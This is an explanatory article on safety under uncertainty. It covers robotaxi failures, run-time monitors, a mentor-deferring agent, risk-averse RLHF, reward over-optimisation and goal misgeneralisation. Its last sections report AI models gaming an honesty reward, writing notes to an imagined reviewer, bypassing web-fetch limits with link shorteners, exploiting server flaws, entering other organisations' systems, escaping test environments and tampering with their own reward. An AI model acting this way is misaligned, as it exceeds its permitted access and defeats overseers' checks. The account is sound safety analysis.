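A better detector of novel objects would probably not have prevented this. The software repeatedly stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but the collision rules treated any unidentified object as a possible person, as a cautious designer would want. The software was wrong about where she was. A camera on the left side showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

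Engineers call the goal of such a pull-over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the name overstates the safety of the stop, since any stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash qualifies. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed their permission before it moved again.

Waiting for permission also left Waymo's cars standing at dark traffic signals two years later. A car should stay put if a person is under it, but it should move out of an ambulance's way. The software can't reliably choose a safe fallback without understanding the scene, which it may have failed to do.

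According to NHTSA (2023), the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a collision in five million miles is only 5 to 39 per cent, so a company could easily drive that far without discovering the fault.

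### Cars that should have stopped

Several of Waymo's problems in 2026 involved cars that kept going instead of stopping. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars meeting new situations as the service spread to 15 US cities. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued a recall in June after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

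In November, California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that one of them had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it also recalled all 4,488 of its cars, because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed them with hand signals.

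A lower threshold for asking for help might have prevented some of these errors, but it would also have produced more requests at dark signals. An insect detector faces the same trade-off between missed novelties and false alarms. In a robotaxi fleet, false alarms can also delay help for cars that need it, because the same operators handle every request.

### Near misses that leave no trace

Waymo says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. A low crash rate is good evidence of safety, but it leaves engineers with few crashes to learn from. Near misses are more common. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

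A program can easily find some near misses in a car's log, such as when the car passes 1 metre from a pedestrian and the rules require 2 metres. Dietterich describes a harder case, which he calls a counterfactual near miss. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car passes at the required distance and its log shows no problem. The car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stayed still.

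Suppose a pedestrian stands half a metre from the car's path and jumps back 2 metres. The log records a distance of 2.5 metres. To discover the near miss, an engineer has to rerun the scene with the pedestrian standing still, which gives a distance of half a metre. In a structural causal model, this means replacing the equation for the pedestrian's movement and leaving the car's equation unchanged.

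It is less clear how the simulated pedestrians should behave instead. People in traffic constantly make way for each other, so if the simulated pedestrians never reacted, every busy crossing would seem full of near misses. But if they react as quickly as the real ones did, the near miss disappears again. The engineer needs a model of how much evasive action people can reasonably be expected to take around a car. Dietterich lists counterfactual hazards among the topics that need more research.

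Missing these cases can also make the software worse. If a company trains its cars on drives that passed the distance check, the training set will include, as an example of good driving, the drive in which the pedestrian had to jump. When the controller causes a near miss, Dietterich proposes generating additional training trajectories, which requires somebody to find the near miss first.

### A monitor that recognises familiar failures

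A robot can choose its next action more easily if it can identify the kind of problem it has. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a run-time monitor for a four-legged Spot robot that reads gauges with a camera. The monitor is a program that looks for known failures and anomalies while the robot is working. In a known failure, the robot may report a wrong value because part of the gauge is hidden or the angle is poor. In an anomaly, such as glare or blur, it can't get a reading at all.

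Ho and colleagues trained one network on 14 videos of successful readings and another on 14 videos of known failures. Both networks predict the next frame of a video, and each should make larger errors on videos unlike those it was trained on. They used conformal prediction on another 45 successes and 37 failures to decide how large an error counts as unusual. The monitor combines the two results.

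| Unusual for the network trained on successes? | Unusual for the network trained on failures? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Success |
| Yes | No | Known failure |
| Yes | Yes | Anomaly |
| No | No | None yet, so the monitor keeps watching |

The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies. The monitor distinguished the three with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and did so earlier than a human observer. The robot can then respond to the specific problem, for instance by moving the camera when a pipe hides the gauge.

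All the videos came from two sites within a single month, and a person steered the robot. Ho and colleagues warn that the thresholds can become outdated if the surroundings, the operator's behaviour or the hardware change. Anomalies made up 39 per cent of the test videos. If they were rarer, there would be more false alarms for each real one, as with the insects. But a false alarm does little harm here, because a robot in front of a gauge can usually stand still and try again, which a car in a junction can't do safely.

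### An agent that defers to a mentor

The monitor can classify an anomaly, but somebody still has to decide how the robot should respond. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids causing disasters, including ones nobody has listed. When it is too unsure to act, it hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human expert.

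The agent starts with many models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level $\beta$, such as 0.99. It then rates each possible policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. This is worst-case planning over an uncertainty set that the agent derives from its own experience. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than this pessimistic estimate.

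Cohen and Hutter proved that if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent will not be the first to cause a given unprecedented event. The event may still happen while the mentor is in control.

The idea behind the proof is that experience cannot rule out a disaster that has never occurred. Let $E$ be the event, and compare the true model of the world with a "doomed" version that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Both versions fit the past equally well, so the agent's observations never favour one over the other. If $w$ is the doomed model's initial probability, the chance that its probability ever drops below $\delta w$ while $E$ has not happened is at most $\delta$. The models that the agent ignores have a combined probability of at most $1-\beta$. The doomed model therefore stays among those the agent considers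 if

$$1 - \beta < \delta w.$$

Causing $E$ then has the worst possible outcome in at least one of these models, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

The designer does not have to name $E$, but the theorem requires the collection of models to contain both the true model and the doomed one. The models must therefore be able to detect $E$ from the agent's actions and observations. $E$ could be "driving off while a camera shows legs beside the wheel", since the images contain the necessary information, but it could not be a harm that no sensor registers.

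The required pessimism can also be extreme. If the doomed model starts with a probability of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 per cent risk, $\beta$ must exceed 0.99999999. Complicated events usually have even smaller initial probabilities.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on the mentor to show it what is safe. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They did not prove that it will do much better than the mentor, and a very pessimistic agent may miss good options that the mentor never tries. The guarantee against unprecedented disasters also doesn't cover any kind that the mentor has already caused. The calculation over so many models is far too large for a car's computer.

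The theory also assumes that the mentor can act as soon as the agent defers. Waymo's cars had to share their mentors, and even if the probability of deferring falls in the long run, any number of cars may request help during one power cut. The Cruise car moved again after a twentieth of a second, before any mentor could have answered. Remote staff could have helped only if the car had stayed still until they had looked at the video.

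## Training language models against their worst outputs

Cohen and Hutter's agent can consult its mentor before each decision. Developers of language models usually collect human judgements earlier, during training, and turn them into a score that a computer can calculate for any answer. The common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. If two answers' scores differ by 2, the usual formula implies an 88 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. In the last stage, the language model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $r$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the model and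 $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before this stage, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

The second term, a drift penalty with strength $\beta$, keeps the model close to its earlier version. Because the objective is an average, many pleasant answers can offset one vicious answer.

### Learning from the lowest-scoring completions

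Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replaced the average in the last stage with CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In one task, the model reads the start of a film review and has to complete it positively. In two others, it reads the start of a text that may be toxic and has to continue it inoffensively. Existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity score the results, so nobody had to compare answers by hand. Each training step works as follows:

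1. Draw a batch of $B$ prompts and let the model complete each one.
2. Score every completion.
3. Keep only the $B_0$ completions with the lowest scores.
4. Update the model using those completions, with the drift penalty still in place.

At first $B_0$ equals $B$, so the model learns from every completion. $B_0$ then falls steadily to $\alpha B$. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted this schedule from CeSoR, the algorithm that Greenberg and colleagues designed to counter "blindness to success". Chaudhary and colleagues also start from a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text, so that it produces some good completions to learn from.

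They tested the method mainly on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and once on GPT-J (6 billion). The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts in a test set of 5,000. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Film reviews, GPT-2 | Jigsaw (toxicity), GPT-2 | RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | Film reviews, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 | −2.67 |
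| Positive or non-toxic examples only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 | −2.47 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 | −1.51 |
| RLHF with CVaR | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 | −1.11 |

CVaR gave the best result in every column. The toxicity gains are several times larger than the variation between training runs. The film-review gain for GPT-2 is less certain because it is about twice its standard error across three runs. The GPT-J column comes from a single run that covered 70 per cent of the training data.

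The cut-off for "hardest" also differs between columns. For film reviews, it covers only prompts with a sentiment score of −2.5 or below, while for toxicity it covers prompts with a score of +5 or below. If these scores are the classifier's raw logits, as seems likely from their size, the toxicity cut-off includes any prompt with more than about a 0.7 per cent probability of being toxic.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that the CVaR model also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, most clearly on the hard ones. This is surprising because optimising the worst outcomes usually lowers the average. One possible reason is that the CVaR model moved further from the original model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of good reviews, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to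 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker drift penalty might have made some of the same gains. Comparing the two methods at equal perplexity would show how much of the improvement comes from CVaR.

The sample completions show that the higher scores can come from reviews that contradict themselves. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The CVaR model continued "was fantastic and I loved", then praised the story and characters. The text scored 0.69, while the ordinary RLHF model's less enthusiastic continuation scored −1.50. The sentiment classifier rewards praise and does not penalise contradictions.

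### One model for several levels of caution

A developer who uses this method has to choose $\alpha$ before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose operator can choose $\alpha$ afterwards, for example setting it low for medical advice and higher for creative writing. Each training prompt comes with its own $\alpha$, which a small network turns into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. This adds about 1 per cent to a model with 70 million parameters.

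The two methods also define the tail differently. Suppose a batch has ten prompts, one hostile and nine polite, and the model answers each ten times. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Chaudhary and colleagues' method would train on the ten lowest-scoring answers of the hundred, which might all come from the hostile prompt. Liu and colleagues use the worst tenth of the answers to each prompt, so their objective also covers a polite prompt that gets a vicious answer one time in ten.

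They trained at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested at levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of the score at two of these levels for two tasks, avoiding harmful answers and completing film reviews positively.

| Pythia-70M | Harm avoidance, α = 0.2 | Harm avoidance, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
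| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separately trained ones. Stating the risk level in an untrained model's prompt worked far less well, with a harm-avoidance score of 0.98 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Liu and colleagues report comparable performance for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

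On harm avoidance, however, the model trained only at $\alpha = 0.1$ scores within 0.1 points of the adjustable one at both levels, so an operator would gain almost nothing on this measure by relaxing the caution. An operator would relax it to get more helpful answers, but the harm score does not measure helpfulness. The film reviews do show a trade-off, although the results varied so much between runs that its size is uncertain.

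Liu and colleagues used another language model, with 31 billion parameters, to judge the answers and check that the gains did not depend on the training reward. On the harm task, it rated the separately trained models better than the adjustable one in 52.5 to 56.4 per cent of comparisons. The adjustable model is therefore slightly less safe, but the independent judgements mostly confirm the ranking.

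Two theorems accompany the experiments. The first proves, under technical assumptions, that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer help. A stationary point need not be the best policy. The second concerns risk levels between the trained ones. If the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible CVaR at every trained level, then its shortfall anywhere in the trained range is at most

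$$\varepsilon + 2Lh,$$

where $h$ is the largest gap between neighbouring trained levels and $L$ limits how fast the CVaR values can change with $\alpha$. Here $h$ is 0.2. The first theorem does not show that $\varepsilon$ is small, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

Neither theorem covers levels below 0.1, the bottom of the trained range. Liu and colleagues want to prevent rare but severe outputs, but an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts makes up only a thousandth of the worst tenth of outputs. Unless its score is extremely low, it hardly affects the objective.

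### When the ratings are wrong

A small $\alpha$ also magnifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates 1 per cent of outcomes by one point, and all of them fall within the worst 5 per cent. The error raises the average by 0.01 but raises the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ by 0.2, 20 times as much.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study what happens when an adversary causes such errors by reversing people's judgements. In each of $K$ rounds, the learner tries a policy, and a person says whether the result is better than a fixed reference. The adversary may reverse at most $C$ of these answers. Regret is the total CVaR that the learner loses over all rounds compared with the best policy. Ni and Lai proved that, with high probability, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

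$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} \;+\; \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features in the reward, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.05$ multiplies the first term, the cost of learning from honest answers, by about 4.5. It multiplies the second, the cost of reversed answers, by 20.

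The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it knows little about, because a false answer does the most damage there. It sets each weight before seeing the answer, so the adversary cannot use the answer to influence it.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption when the reward is the quality of a text. The experiments did not use a language model. The learner chose among nine policies with four possible outcomes. With 6,000 rounds, 20 reversed answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version without the weighting. An algorithm that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either version, because it allowed for less uncertainty. But with 80 reversed answers, its estimated range for the reward failed to contain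 the true reward in every trial. The experiment therefore supports the weighting, but it does not establish whether caution about false ratings reduces regret in a training run of ordinary length.

### Optimising a reward too far

Even when raters are honest, their ratings capture only part of what people want, and a risk measure can guard only against outputs that receive low reward. If the reward model gives a high score to polite but dangerous medical advice, that advice never falls in the low-reward tail, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

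Such mistakes may matter little while the language model's answers resemble the limited set the reward model learned from, but further training tends to move the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimisation, an example of the optimizer's curse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models on its ratings. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, its score on that model kept rising, while its score on the large one rose at first and then fell. A stronger drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

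Real training runs have had similar problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company undid three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had learned to pile on disclaimers to raise its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. It had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

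One remedy applies robust optimisation to the reward itself. The developer trains several reward models, treats them as an uncertainty set, and judges each answer by its lowest score. Suppose five models score one answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and all five score another answer 6. The first answer has the higher average, 6.8, but the developer prefers the second because its lowest score is 6 rather than 2. A less drastic version subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models from the average score. If the penalty is half the variance, the first answer scores about 3.9 and the second still scores 6.

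Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both versions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. When they generated many answers and picked the highest-scoring one, either version almost eliminated over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced it, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that some forms of over-optimisation persisted because all the reward models made the same error. If they all overrate long answers, for example, there is no disagreement to penalise. Reward models that differed from the earliest stage of training made better ensembles than those that differed only in the final stage.

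Causal reward models address shared errors directly. Length is often a spurious feature. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and a reward model may then learn to reward length itself. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues group answers by such a feature and penalise differences between the groups' reward distributions. This reduced several biases, including those towards length and flattery. Like group DRO, the method requires someone to name the spurious feature.

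Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to list the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy. They generate pairs of answers that differ in one of these qualities. They also generate pairs that differ mainly in style and label these as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, rose by up to 5.4 per cent. The designer no longer has to list the irrelevant features, but a quality missing from the list of relevant ones may still get too little weight.

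### Reaching the end without the coin

A correct reward does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the original game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was trained on these levels and then tested with the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often missed the coin.

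The training reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But going to the end of the level earned just as much, and seems to have been easier to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the usual definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts capably after a distribution shift but earns a low reward, and its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a different goal. An agent that ran into an enemy because the scenery had changed would not fit this definition, because it would no longer be acting capably.

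A score that looks like partial success may not by itself show whether an agent is seeking the coin or collecting it incidentally. In an experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent probably collected most of its coins just because they were on its way, and the small difference might come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

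Position plays the same role here as colour did in the coloured digits. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so comparing the levels could not show which goal was intended.

The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level, so even limited variation was enough to break the link between the coin and the end of the level. However, the designers knew what to vary because they had chosen the misleading feature themselves.

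The *CoinRun* experiment also tested an agent called ACE, which kept learning in the altered levels without reward. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Language models now act as agents that browse websites and run programs, and some of their failures involve considerable skill. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken without authorisation:

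- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model roughly followed its instructions, but on a page that was unsuitable for practice.

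Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious incidents that had come to light over the summer, four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic suspects that the models saw evidence of the real internet but interpreted it to fit their belief that they were in a simulation. If so, noticing signs of an unfamiliar situation was not enough, because the models noticed them and did not change their behaviour.

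How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on the setting. A search of about 481 million transcripts found these four cases of comparable severity, or one in 120 million. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against misuse. A training method that sampled episodes at random from all uses would almost never include such failures, even though they occurred in about a fifth of the runs in this test.

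Anthropic suspects that the summer incidents were partly caused by faulty rewards in training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, or only by cheating. That would make them different from the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where the reward was correct, though the actions may look similar. To test the idea, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much.

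The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the actual incidents, since the researchers deliberately chose 80 faulty tasks. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

Of the four defences, outlier detection comes closest to what Anthropic has used. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. However, it checks only for listed kinds of behaviour, so it is more like the Spot robot's check for known failures than a detector of anything unusual. In a spring review, the company also flagged more than 10 per cent of the training tasks in use as faulty, then repaired or removed them. People had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such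 tasks as false alarms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

Anthropic's August account describes no test of robust optimisation, CVaR or causal learning against these failures. The CVaR experiments with language models scored short pieces of text, so they do not show whether the method would restrain an agent that takes many steps on a computer.

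Optimising CVaR would not correct a reward that favours cheating. Suppose a training task has no honest solution, an honest report of failure scores 0, and cheating always scores 1. A model that always cheats has the highest average score and the highest CVaR at every $\alpha$, so the remedy is to repair the task rather than lower $\alpha$.
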